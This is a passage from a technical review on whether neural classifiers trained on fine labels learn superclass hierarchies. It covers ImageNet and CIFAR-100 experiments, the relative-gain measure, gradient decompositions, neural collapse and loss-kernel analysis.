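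They also plotted ResNet-50's confusion matrix after epochs 1, 5 and 200, with the classes ordered by the WordNet tree. Blocks along the diagonal were already visible in the early matrices. The order came from the taxonomy, not the confusions, so these blocks avoid the circularity in the reordered matrices of Alsallakh and colleagues. Gaps inside the blocks show that WordNet only partly matches the early mistakes.

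### Smaller pictures and text

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with 77% fine-label accuracy learned the 20 official superclasses sooner than random groups of classes, but the difference was smaller than on ImageNet and clearest on the training images. Malashin and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to loosely defined superclasses, such as the two vehicle superclasses, and to each superclass having only five classes.

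The size of the groups also limits what accuracy can show. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-100 network kept 22.8% of its mistakes inside the correct superclass. That is more than five times the 4% expected by chance, whereas the ImageNet networks only doubled their chance level of 44%. But if the ResNet-18 had the same share, its accuracy would be about 82% on superclasses and about 78% on random groups. Two curves that end this close together can't differ much earlier in training, however strongly the mistakes follow the taxonomy. The accuracy curves therefore show a weaker effect on CIFAR-100, but the underlying grouping is not necessarily weaker.

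The text experiment used DBPedia, a dataset of 630,000 short texts in 14 classes. Malashin and colleagues sorted the classes into five groups, such as works (albums, films and written works) and eukaryotes (artists, athletes, office holders, animals and plants). They trained BERT, a language model, on the 14 fine labels for three epochs. Its final error was 0.67% on the fine classes, 0.48% on random groups and 0.37% on the real groups. The curves for real and random groups separated within the first few hundred steps.

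These errors imply that 45% of the mistakes stayed inside the real groups and 28% inside the random ones. For groups of these sizes, chance alone should give about 18%. With so few classes, one random grouping can easily put a commonly confused pair together, so an average over many random groupings would have been a better control. A larger limitation is that BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was trained on the 14 labels. It may have learned the grouping during pretraining, so the result is weak evidence on whether networks can learn a hierarchy from fine labels alone.

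*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports a related result for language models during their original training. It tracks the probabilities that a model gives to nouns after two classes of verbs, verbs of motion (where "airport" is a typical noun) and verbs that take "to" and a recipient (where "family" is). Early in training, a typical noun's probability rose and fell together across all the verbs of a class, and the verbs diverged only later. The model therefore seems to learn how a class of verbs behaves before it learns the individual verbs. The order is the same, but the setting differs because a language model's input also contains words, which the model can group by the contexts they share.

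### Whether superclasses are simply easier

Relative accuracy has an obvious weakness. Before any training, guessing already gives about 44% on the three groups, which is half of the random groups' final score, while it gives 0.1% on the 1,000 fine classes. A curve that starts halfway up will reach 95% sooner than one that starts at zero. Malashin and colleagues correct for this with the relative gain:

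relative gain = (accuracy now − accuracy by guessing) / (best accuracy − accuracy by guessing).

Suppose a network has 40% fine accuracy and 88% superclass accuracy at some point on its way to 79% and 97.7%. The random-group column uses the formula above:

| | Fine classes | Random groups | Real superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by guessing | 0.1% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy now | 40% | 66.2% | 88% |
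| Best accuracy | 79% | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| Relative accuracy | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Relative gain | 51% | 51% | 82% |

The random groups appear far ahead of the fine classes in relative accuracy, but not in relative gain. This always happens because random-group accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing equals *a*(1 − Σ*p*²), and the factor in brackets cancels when we divide by the same expression for the best accuracy. In the measured curves for ResNet-50, the relative gains of the random groups and fine classes coincided, while that of the real superclasses rose much faster. The number and sizes of the groups therefore can't explain the superclasses' early rise.

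Relative gain doesn't account for the ceiling at 100%. At 95% of its peak, ResNet-50's superclass accuracy is 92.8%, which leaves an error of 7.2%, more than three times the final 2.3%. For the random groups, the error at the same threshold is about 17%, only 1.35 times the final 12.4%. Measured by error, the network is therefore further from its final result on superclasses at epoch 6 than on random groups at epoch 64.

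Malashin and colleagues also plotted this kind of measure, the current error divided by the final error, minus one. For about the first 10 to 20 epochs, it was much higher for superclasses than for fine classes or random groups. After that, the three curves were similar, so superclass and fine-class errors were shrinking roughly in proportion, and the share of mistakes that crossed a superclass boundary was already close to its final value of about 11%. ResNet-50 therefore seems to have finished learning which superclass each class belongs to within the first tenth of training.

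This supports only a mild form of coarse-to-fine learning, since the network also learns fine classes during the early epochs and superclass accuracy keeps rising until the end. Some superclass decisions are also hard. ResNet-18 makes 61% more superclass mistakes than ResNet-50 but only about 44% more fine-class mistakes, so the larger network helps more with the task that is supposed to be simpler.

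We can also set a lower limit on the share of mistakes that stayed within the real superclasses at epoch 6. Accuracy on the random groups had not yet reached 95% of its peak, so by the formula, fine accuracy was below about 71%. Superclass accuracy was at least 92.8%. The share must therefore have been at least three quarters, compared with the 44% expected by chance. This estimate doesn't use relative accuracy or relative gain, and it makes a purely arithmetical explanation very hard to defend.

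If networks learn superclasses early by themselves, providing the superclasses should help mainly at the start of training. Brust and Denzler built a class hierarchy into training in *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018). Early training was faster on all three datasets, but final accuracy rose only on ImageNet and a bird species dataset, not on CIFAR-100. Malashin and colleagues regard the CIFAR-100 result as support for their view and attribute the ImageNet improvement to Brust and Denzler's use of squared error instead of cross-entropy. The faster start also suggests that ordinary networks learn superclasses more slowly than they could.

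### The missing control for visual similarity

A random grouping separates classes that look alike. It may put one breed of terrier with teapots and another with trucks, so the network must distinguish the two breeds to group them correctly. Any grouping that kept lookalikes together would have an advantage over a random one, even if it were based on blue and green backgrounds. WordNet's superclasses had this advantage in the experiments, but it may come from appearance alone.

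A better control would use groups of the same sizes, built from visual similarity without consulting a taxonomy. If the real superclasses still came first, visual similarity as measured by that control would not be enough to explain the order. Malashin and colleagues suggest learning hierarchies directly from the data in future work, but their aim is to find better descriptions of how the classes are related.

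The closest available evidence comes from networks that had already been trained. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) measured the similarity of all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes in meaning, with five formulas based on WordNet, and in appearance, with three comparisons of raw pixels and with GIST, the summary of edges that Zeman and colleagues used. They also recorded how often five ResNet-32 networks confused each pair. The ranking of pairs by confusion correlated at 0.39 with the ranking by meaning and at 0.21 with the ranking by visual similarity.

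So the simplest kinds of visual similarity don't account for the confusions. Knowing only whether two labels were the same also gave a correlation of 0.21, because the comparison included each class paired with itself. But pixels and GIST miss much of what makes animals look alike, such as fur and eyes. The visual measures, including the confusions, also agreed poorly with one another (an average correlation of 0.17, against 0.89 for the measures of meaning). Because there is no single measure of visual similarity, a convincing experiment would need to control for several. The largest disagreements Brust and Denzler found all involved "forest" paired with an animal. The two are far apart in WordNet, but the animals often stand in front of trees.

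### The attempt to explain the order by blur

Malashin and colleagues tested one explanation based on appearance. Any picture is a sum of patterns that vary slowly or quickly from pixel to pixel, known as low and high image frequencies. Blurring removes the high ones. Under this explanation, low frequencies are enough to tell an animal from an artefact, telling two terriers apart takes fine detail, and networks learn to use low frequencies first. If so, blurring should reduce a network's accuracy less early in training than at the end.

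A blurring test compared each network's accuracy on sharp validation pictures with its accuracy on pictures blurred by different amounts. It used ResNet-50 checkpoints from epochs 10 and 195 and transformer checkpoints from epochs 5 and 140. Neither network relied more on low frequencies at the earlier checkpoint, for superclasses or for fine classes.

This is evidence against the explanation, but it has two limitations. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its peak superclass accuracy at epoch 6, so most of the superclass learning had already happened by the checkpoint at epoch 10. The networks had also trained on sharp pictures, so part of the loss may come from blurred pictures being unfamiliar.

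The result also doesn't contradict the finding that inspired the test. *Frequency Principle* (2019), by Xu and colleagues, reports that networks often fit low frequencies before high ones, but it explicitly refers to response frequency, which is how quickly the output changes as the input changes. If a picture of a husky is slowly morphed through a dozen other breeds and finally into a truck, a function that outputs the fine class changes at every breed, while one that outputs "animal" or "artefact" changes once. The superclass function has the lower response frequency even if it depends on sharp details such as whiskers. A network could therefore learn superclasses first because they make a smoother function, and the blur test would not detect it. Malashin and colleagues note that measuring response frequency directly would require a Fourier transform in as many dimensions as the picture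 has inputs, and that classes have no natural order.

Even in images, networks sometimes learn high frequencies before low ones. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), networks trained on artificial datasets with distinctive patterns in different frequency bands first learned whichever frequencies best distinguished the classes. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that networks often learn low frequencies first in practice because these account for most of the structure in real datasets. This resembles the linear theory, in which networks learn the strongest shared feature first.

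### Do updates from one class help its relatives?

Accuracy changes only when a network's top answer changes, but gradients can reveal a grouping in pictures that the network already classifies correctly. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a small training step on one picture also lowers the loss on another. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, a step of size ε on the first picture changes the loss on the second by about −ε *g*₁·*g*₂. A positive dot product means the step lowers both losses.

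One experiment compared gradients for pairs from roughly 3,000 pictures while a ResNet-20 trained on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100, reaching about 60% accuracy. Pictures from different classes in the same superclass had better-aligned gradients than the baseline, which was pairs from different classes in general. Pairs in which both classes were living or both were non-living also exceeded the baseline, but by less. Both groups stayed above it throughout training, although all the alignments fell towards zero as the network began to overfit.

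The baseline is the average over all pairs of different classes, which is also what a random grouping would score on average. Comparing against many shuffled groupings would be more complete, because it would also show how far a single random grouping might deviate from that average. Still, visual similarity doesn't guarantee the result, because a training step that raises the score for "husky" will often raise it on pictures of malamutes too, which makes their loss worse. The features the two classes share have to help enough to outweigh this competition.

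### Splitting the gradient along a taxonomy

In *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, Yamada and colleagues developed a test with shuffled groupings. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. If a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog, and 0.05 each for car and truck, the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05).

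We can describe the same four numbers by coordinates that follow the taxonomy. The superclass coordinate is (cat + dog − car − truck)/2. The within-superclass coordinates are (cat − dog)/√2 and (car − truck)/√2. The divisors ensure that the squares of the coordinates add up to the squared length of the gradient. We lose nothing by switching to three coordinates, since the four entries of the gradient always sum to zero. The table compares this picture with one on which the network hesitates between "cat" and "truck":

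| Probabilities (cat, dog, car, truck) | Length of superclass part | Length of within-superclass part | Within-superclass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 83% |
| 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 51% |

Both rows have the same loss, and only the split between the two parts shows which confusion remains.

For CIFAR-100, 19 coordinates compare the 20 superclasses with one another, and four more for each superclass compare its five classes, for a total of 80 within-superclass coordinates and 99 overall. Yamada and colleagues used a ResNet-34 to compute the gradient for every test picture and measured what fraction of its length fell in each of these two groups of coordinates. They summarised the two fractions by their entropy, −Σ*p* ln *p*, where *p* now stands for each fraction. The entropy is highest (0.69) when the fractions are equal and falls as one grows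 larger than the other.

The trained network had an entropy of 0.576 with the true tree. With 1,000 trees of the same shape but randomly assigned classes, the entropy averaged 0.632 with a spread of 0.001, so the difference is far larger than shuffling produces. The network showed no such difference before training. Over 200 epochs, the within-superclass share rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

The final within-superclass share of 0.74 should be compared with a chance level of 67%. Of the 99 coordinates, 80 lie within superclasses, so a gradient with no relation to the taxonomy would have within-superclass and superclass parts with lengths in the ratio √80 to √19, which gives a within-superclass share of 67%. The corresponding share of squared length is 81%, and using that as the baseline would wrongly place the trained network below chance, with more of its gradient in the superclass part than expected.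 The shuffled trees confirm the 67% baseline, because their measured entropy of about 0.63 matches a share of 67%, while a share of 81% would give 0.49. The network therefore started close to chance and ended about seven percentage points above it.

A simplified calculation helps interpret the seven points. Suppose that, on each picture, all the misplaced probability goes to a single wrong class. If that class is in the correct superclass, the within-superclass share is 100%. If it is in another superclass, the share is still two thirds, because the coordinates also distinguish one class from the other four in its superclass. An overall share of 0.74 then corresponds to roughly a quarter of the misplaced probability staying inside the correct superclass, so most of the confusion crosses superclass boundaries. This is close to the earlier CIFAR-100 network, where 22.8% of mistakes stayed inside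 the correct superclass. The p-value is very small because the shuffled trees vary little, so it does not measure how closely the network follows the taxonomy.

Yamada and colleagues interpret the rising share as coarse-to-fine learning. The rise shows that the superclass part of the gradient shrank faster than the rest. However, the share would also rise in a network that learned superclass and fine distinctions at the same time but ended up better at superclasses. The rise supports a coarse-to-fine order only if most of it happens while fine accuracy is still low. The shuffled trees also separate classes that look alike, just as random groups do, so a tree built from visual features such as fur, wheels and backgrounds might beat them too.

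## Whether the hierarchy lasts to the end of training

In the ResNet-50 of Malashin and colleagues, the match with WordNet declined in the second half of training while superclass accuracy kept rising. Both can happen because a correct fine answer is also a correct superclass answer, however far the class lies from others in its superclass. Theory predicts that if training continues long enough, the distances between classes will stop reflecting superclasses altogether.

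### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training pictures. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the representations just before the logits moved towards the same simple layout, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

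- All training pictures of a class have nearly the same representation.
- Measured from their common average, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle. For *C* classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(*C* − 1), which makes it the widest angle that all pairs can share.
- The last layer's weight vector for a class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The network assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean.

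With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle. No two classes are closer together than any other two, so there is no pair to group. Four classes form a tetrahedron, for example with these coordinates:

| Class mean | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| car | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| truck | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every pair is √8, or 2.83, apart, so the cat is as far from the dog as from the truck. If we double the *x* values, the cat stays 2.83 from the dog but becomes 4.47 from the car and the truck, which gives a hierarchy. A hierarchy requires unequal distances, so complete collapse, which makes them all equal, must erase any superclass structure that the distances showed earlier.

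A linear probe would miss this loss. In the table, *x* separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but *y* separates cats and cars from dogs and trucks just as well, and *z* separates cats and trucks from dogs and cars. With any number of classes, a probe on fully collapsed representations can separate the classes under any grouping, including a random one. High probe accuracy on superclasses late in training is evidence of a hierarchy only if random groupings of the classes score lower.

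### Tracking the match with WordNet

Malashin and colleagues measure the distance between two classes using a quantity called mutual cover. To compare huskies with malamutes, for example, they draw the same number of training pictures from each class and split each sample into a query half and a support half. For each husky in the query half, they find the nearest malamute in the support half. They then compute the share of these huskies whose nearest malamute lies within a given radius. Mutual cover is the average of this share over all radii from zero to some maximum, and the distance between the classes is one minus the mutual cover.

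A husky whose nearest malamute is at distance *d* counts towards every radius above *d*, so it contributes 1 − *d*/*r*, where *r* is the maximum radius. If no *d* exceeds *r*, the distance between the classes is the average distance to the nearest neighbour, divided by *r*. For example, if *r* is 10 and the nearest malamutes of three huskies are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the mutual cover is 0.8 and the distance between the classes is 0.2. The final step correlates these distances with those in WordNet.

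The same calculation within one class gives its self-cover, which should increasingly exceed mutual cover as a network learns to separate classes. This did not happen in ResNet-50's original representations. Malashin and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary distances mostly reflected the shape of the whole cloud of pictures rather than the relations between classes. They therefore measured distances only after compressing the representations with UMAP, which adjusts for how densely pictures lie in each region. After this step, the gap between self-cover and mutual cover grew as expected.

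However, UMAP could cause part of the later decline. It starts by linking each picture to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Once the classes are compact and the sample is large enough, all 15 neighbours of a husky may be other huskies. The links then don't show whether huskies lie nearer to malamutes or to trucks, so UMAP has little basis for placing the classes relative to one another. The correlation with WordNet could therefore fall even if the original representations kept their hierarchy.

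The decline may also be small. When Malashin and colleagues compared several distance measures on ResNet-50, mutual cover gave a correlation of 0.31 at the first stage, 0.59 just before the logits and 0.60 at the logits. They don't state which epoch these figures come from, but if they describe the finished network, the correlation ended close to its peak of about 0.6. The rapid rise over the first five epochs is much better established than the later loss of structure.

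### Collapse among superclasses

Malashin and colleagues studied collapse in a different network, a ResNet-152, which they trained for 350 epochs without the usual augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures, for instance by flipping or cropping them. The network classified nearly 100% of its training pictures correctly but only 65% of the validation pictures. They observed the decline in the correlation with WordNet in the ResNet-50, which they trained with augmentation, so the study does not link that decline to collapse within a single network.

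They measured collapse on the training images for the 1,000 fine classes and for the three large superclasses. For each superclass, they averaged the means of its fine classes and, separately, those classes' weight vectors in the last layer. Signs of three of the four properties appeared earlier for the superclasses than for the fine classes: low variation within a group, alignment between weights and means, and agreement with the nearest-mean rule. This fits coarse-to-fine learning. But the variation within a superclass can't fall to zero, because the network would then give terriers and goldfish the same representation and couldn't tell them apart.

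The superclass means did not reach the equal-angle arrangement. It would be easy to read this as a hierarchy resisting collapse, but complete collapse of the fine classes would have the same result. Suppose all 1,000 class means have length 1 and are equally far apart. The mean of a group of *n* classes then has a length of

√((1000 − *n*) / (999*n*)),

which is 0.030 for the 522 artefacts, 0.039 for the 398 animals and 0.107 for the 80 others. The angles between these means are 148°, 108° and 104°, whereas an equal-angle arrangement would have three angles of 120°. Three random groups of the same sizes would have exactly the same lengths and angles.

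Complete collapse would erase almost all the separation between the two largest superclasses, animals and artefacts. By the same calculation, their centres would be only 0.067 apart, while any two fine classes would be 1.41 apart.

The ResNet-152 did not collapse fully. Malashin and colleagues describe its convergence as moderate, as it was for the ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues. On a UMAP map of individual images, the fine classes formed separate clusters with no visible relation to WordNet. On a map of the class means, the WordNet structure gradually faded but was still visible at the last epoch. Malashin and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to averaging, which reduces noise, and expect a larger network to collapse fully if it trains for longer.

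UMAP's reliance on neighbours could also explain the difference. On a map of class means, each class is a single point, so its nearest neighbours are other classes, and UMAP has to use the distances between classes. The map of class means is therefore better evidence of whether a hierarchy survives than the map of pictures. Both maps were judged by eye, though, so they can't show how much of the hierarchy remained.

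### A rise and fall in artificial languages

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tracked the same process in data whose structure they had designed. In their simplest experiment, each input has an identification number, a word for a colour variant such as "dark red" and a word for a shape variant such as "small circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, including "red circle" and "red square". The labels are one-hot, so nothing in them links a red circle to a red square. Each of the 800 inputs has a different identification number, which the network can use to memorise that input.

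They trained transformers of various sizes for 10,000 epochs and compared the last layer's representations with two idealised patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2). In the collapsed pattern, inputs with the same label are similar and inputs with different labels are all equally dissimilar. The representations matched the semantic pattern closely by about epoch 30, with correlations close to 1 in some networks, but this match later declined. The match with the collapsed pattern grew throughout training.

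These correlations need careful interpretation because the two patterns overlap. Inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so they are the most similar pairs in either pattern. By our calculation, the patterns correlate at 0.71, so a completely collapsed network would still appear to match the semantic pattern quite well. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, which the collapsed pattern predicts are all equally similar. The semantic structure still strengthened early and weakened later. This control is the strongest part of the study, and tests with superclasses could use it too.

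Larger networks matched the semantic pattern more closely early in training and then collapsed further. This is evidence against the idea that networks group related classes only because they lack the space to separate them.

Their two other languages are closer to real ones. In one, the object of a sentence depends on the class of the subject and the class of the verb, and some verb classes are much more common than others. The same rise and fall appeared, but some similarities between labels remained at the end, probably because the labels were not equally common. (With unequal class frequencies, theory no longer predicts equal distances.)

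In the other language, the last word depends on an earlier word whose position is determined by a grammatical tree. The semantic structure peaked later, and faint blocks remained after 10,000 epochs, especially in networks with 8 or 16 dimensions. This language's 16 labels need at least 15 dimensions to be equally far apart, so the 8-dimensional networks could not have collapsed completely. The 16-dimensional networks had enough dimensions, so their remaining structure must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree is harder to learn and may favour the coarser organisation.

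This is good evidence that a semantic structure can form under one-hot labels and that further training can remove it. It is less direct evidence about ImageNet, because the same colour can appear with different shapes, whereas each fine class sits inside a superclass. The visual features that two pictures of dogs share are also much harder to identify than a repeated word.

### Why the structure forms and then fades

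To explain the early rise, Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler model. It represents an input by adding up one learned vector per feature and scaling the sum to length 1. They fixed the last layer's weight vectors in the equal-angle arrangement and calculated the first training step, assuming that the network starts with no strong preference for any label. With *m* examples per label, the step moves an input's representation towards each label's weight vector in proportion to

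*m* × (number of shared attributes), plus 1 for the input's own label.

With five examples per label, a red circle moves towards "red circle" with a strength of 11, towards "red square" and "blue circle" with a strength of 5, and towards "blue square" with a strength of 0. This happens because red circles and red squares share the same vector for "red", so an update from either one moves both. The same mechanism linked dolphins and deer in the linear network with one-hot labels.

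Related work on language models supports this account of the learning order. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (2025), Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive the same 1/*s* learning times as the linear theory for a simplified language model trained with squared error. A small transformer separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and finer groups between epochs 40 and 200. However, the targets in this work contain the hierarchy, because related contexts share possible next words.

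Zhao and colleagues proved that the representations in their model end up equally far apart if training reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't cover the steps between the first and the last, but in simulations the semantic structure grew and then faded. Without the scaling to length 1, the model keeps this structure even at the end of training.

The linear network from the earlier example helps show why. With *a* = *b* = 1 and the same starting strength of 0.0001, we can calculate the distances between class means in its hidden layer:

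| Time | Dolphin to deer | Dolphin to ship | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.014 | 0.024 | 1.7 |
| 2τ | 0.10 | 1.19 | 11.4 |
| 5τ | 1.17 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| End | 1.41 | 1.80 | 1.3 |

The ratio rises because the network first learns to separate animals from vehicles. It then falls as the network learns to separate dolphins from deer, even though animals and vehicles don't move closer together. A fading hierarchy can therefore mean that the network has learned the fine distinctions while keeping the broad ones.

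At the end of training, the outputs are equally far apart because they match the one-hot labels, but the hidden layer still has a weak hierarchy. A correlation would not show this fading. In this noiseless example, the distances correlate perfectly with the taxonomy in every row of the table, even though the ratio of distances between superclasses to distances within them falls from 11.4 to 1.3. To tell whether a hierarchy is fading, researchers should report this ratio as well as the correlation.

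### Testing only the last checkpoint

A test on the last checkpoint of a collapsed network can find no hierarchy even though one was present for much of training. That result correctly describes the final distances, but it is a false negative about whether the network ever learned the hierarchy. Several checkpoints are needed to tell a network that lost its superclass structure from one that never had any. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the timing of this loss may reconcile collapse theory with earlier reports of class relations in image classifiers, including *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*

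It is also better to test for the hierarchy on held-out pictures, where more of the structure is likely to survive. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several networks on five small datasets until the training loss was almost zero. Variation within classes often became very small on the training pictures but remained substantial on the test pictures in every case. With more training data, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed less collapse on the training pictures and more on the test pictures. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) report that collapse does occur on test pictures, but much more slowly than on training pictures.

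Earlier layers may also retain the hierarchy. In a small network that Hui and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. Zhao and colleagues found that semantic structure could persist in the early and middle layers of their colour–shape networks. In their other two languages, though, the upper layers often had strong semantic structure, so no single layer is always the best place to look for it.

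Hui and colleagues provide some evidence that collapse removes useful structure as well as visible clusters. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, then trained copies from different checkpoints further on the eight fine classes. Copies from more collapsed checkpoints had lower accuracy on the fine classes. This network lost distinctions within superclasses, whereas the concern with fine labels is losing the superclasses themselves, but in both cases collapse removes relations that the training labels don't require.

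### How close ordinary training comes to collapse

Neural collapse normally requires a network to classify every training image correctly and then continue training. Early stopping, which ends training once validation accuracy stops improving, can prevent collapse. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) notes that strong augmentation often keeps networks from reaching 100% training accuracy. In Malashin and colleagues' experiments, even random horizontal flips stopped the ResNet-152 from collapsing.

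Many studies of collapse therefore use training methods that few people would choose for a practical classifier. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) left augmentation out of their main experiments because they wanted to study collapse rather than maximize accuracy. The ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues reached test accuracies between 50% and 64%, far below the 79% of the ResNet-50 trained with augmentation.

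Training settings also matter. According to *Unpacking Softmax*, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, seems necessary for clear collapse. For a ResNet-18 on small datasets, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) found that weight decay had more effect in the layers that produce the representations than in the last layer. Zhu and colleagues saw collapse with three training algorithms and concluded that the choice of algorithm was not the cause. But *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found that Adam and ordinary stochastic gradient descent lead to collapse, while AdamW, a common choice for transformers, does not. It also warns that in realistic training the usual measures level off at small values above zero, which can make a network look collapsed when it isn't.

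Some networks also have too few dimensions to reach the equal-angle arrangement on ImageNet, however long they train. A thousand equally distant class means need 999 dimensions, but the representation before the logits has only 512 in a ResNet-18 and 768 in the vision transformer that Malashin and colleagues used. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have 2,048 dimensions, so for them training is the main obstacle.

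Complete collapse is therefore unlikely in an accurate ImageNet classifier trained with augmentation, and researchers should usually still find some superclass structure in its last checkpoint. False negatives are a bigger risk with small datasets such as CIFAR-10, particularly if researchers train without augmentation and measure distances on the training images.

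## Testing for shared weights with loss covariance and data influence

A network could place terriers near spaniels in its representations and still use different weights to recognise them. Distances between representations can't rule this out, because they describe the network at a single setting of its weights. A more direct test is to change the weights slightly and group the pictures whose losses rise and fall together.

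Fort and colleagues' gradient comparison is a simple version of this test, because it moves the weights in one direction, the one a training step on the first picture would take. Adam and colleagues' loss kernel uses thousands of random changes to the weights instead.

### How the loss kernel works

Suppose we make four slightly altered copies of a trained network and record each copy's loss on three pictures (the numbers are invented):

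| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| malamute | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| truck | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

To get the covariance of two pictures' losses, we multiply their deviations from their means in each copy, add up the products and divide by the number of copies minus one. The husky deviates by −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the malamute by −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so their covariance is 0.04/3, or 0.013. The covariance of the husky and the truck is 0.04, which is three times as large only because the truck's loss varies much more. Dividing each covariance by the two pictures' standard deviations corrects for this and gives correlations with the husky of 0.89 for the malamute and 0.30 for the truck. Adam and colleagues use correlations for most of their analysis. Four copies are far too few in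 practice, since a correlation of 0.30 could easily arise by chance.

The choice of copies matters, because large random changes would ruin the network on every picture. Adam and colleagues draw the weights *w* with a probability proportional to

exp(−β*L*(*w*)) · exp(−γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²/2),

where *L* is the total training loss and *w*\* stands for the trained weights. The first factor makes copies with a high loss rare, and the second keeps the copies close to the trained network. The settings β and γ control the strength of these two restrictions. Researchers call γ the localisation strength.

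Singular learning theory provides the reason for sampling low-loss weights. It is a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Neural networks are such models. For example, if we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve those out of it, the network's outputs stay the same. The size of a single weight or gradient can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function. The theory studies the whole set of weights with nearly the same loss, and the loss kernel samples the part of this set around the trained network.

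Adam and colleagues sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on a random batch of training pictures, pulls them back towards *w*\* and adds a random change. For Inception-v1, they ran 15 separate chains of steps from the trained weights, discarded the first 100 steps of each chain and kept 500 copies of the weights from each. Running all 7,500 copies on 10,000 validation pictures took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. At these settings, each step undoes only about a tenth of a weight's displacement from *w*\*, so consecutive copies are similar and the 7,500 copies contain much less information than independent ones would.

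When the changes are small, the loss kernel is closely related to the gradient comparison. A small change δ alters the loss on a picture with gradient *g* by about *g*·δ. If the changes are equally large in every direction, the covariance of two losses is therefore proportional to *g*₁·*g*₂, the quantity Fort and colleagues measured. The low-loss factor shrinks the changes in directions where the loss rises steeply. In the Inception-v1 experiment, β gave the average training loss a weight of 20 and γ was 4,000, so the loss dominates only in directions where its curvature exceeds 200. In flatter directions, the two methods should give similar results if the losses respond roughly linearly.

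### A check with two arithmetic tasks

If two pictures depend on entirely separate weights, the theory predicts a covariance of exactly zero. The total loss and the squared distance from the trained weights are then each a sum of two parts with no weights in common. The probability of a copy therefore splits into two independent factors, so a change that affects one picture provides no information about the other.

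Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 perfectly. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The two tasks used different symbols for the numbers, to encourage the network to solve them separately. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between addition and division problems were tightly concentrated around zero, while those within each task were much larger. In a UMAP plot of the correlations, the two tasks formed separate clusters. A small third cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

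This is decent evidence that the kernel can detect separate mechanisms, but Adam and colleagues don't know whether the transformer uses separate weights for the two tasks. A covariance of zero doesn't prove that it does, because two problems could share many weights while changes that help both cancel out changes that help one and hurt the other. The test also has only two unrelated tasks, so it can't show whether the kernel would recover groups within groups.

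### What Adam and colleagues measured on ImageNet

The kernel links pictures with the same label whatever the rest of the network has learned, because random changes to the last layer's weights for "husky" raise or lower the losses of all husky pictures together. The effect is so strong that Adam and colleagues could perfectly recover the labels from an untrained network after ten sampling steps. They therefore removed links between pictures with the same label before drawing their maps, and excluded such pairs when counting neighbours.

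They identified most of the hierarchy by eye from UMAP maps. The map of the trained network separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs gradually gave way to other mammals such as primates, then to birds, with reptiles, crustaceans and insects nearby. Musical instruments and vehicles also had their own regions.

Adam and colleagues compared the correlations with WordNet using a score called lift. For each picture, they took the 30 other pictures with the highest correlations to it and calculated how often these neighbours shared a WordNet category with it at a given depth. Lift is this rate divided by the rate for random pairs, so if 40% of neighbours and 10% of random pairs shared a category, the lift would be 4. Neighbours shared categories more often than random pairs did. Lift was highest at intermediate depths and was higher for pictures whose classes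 lie deeper in WordNet.

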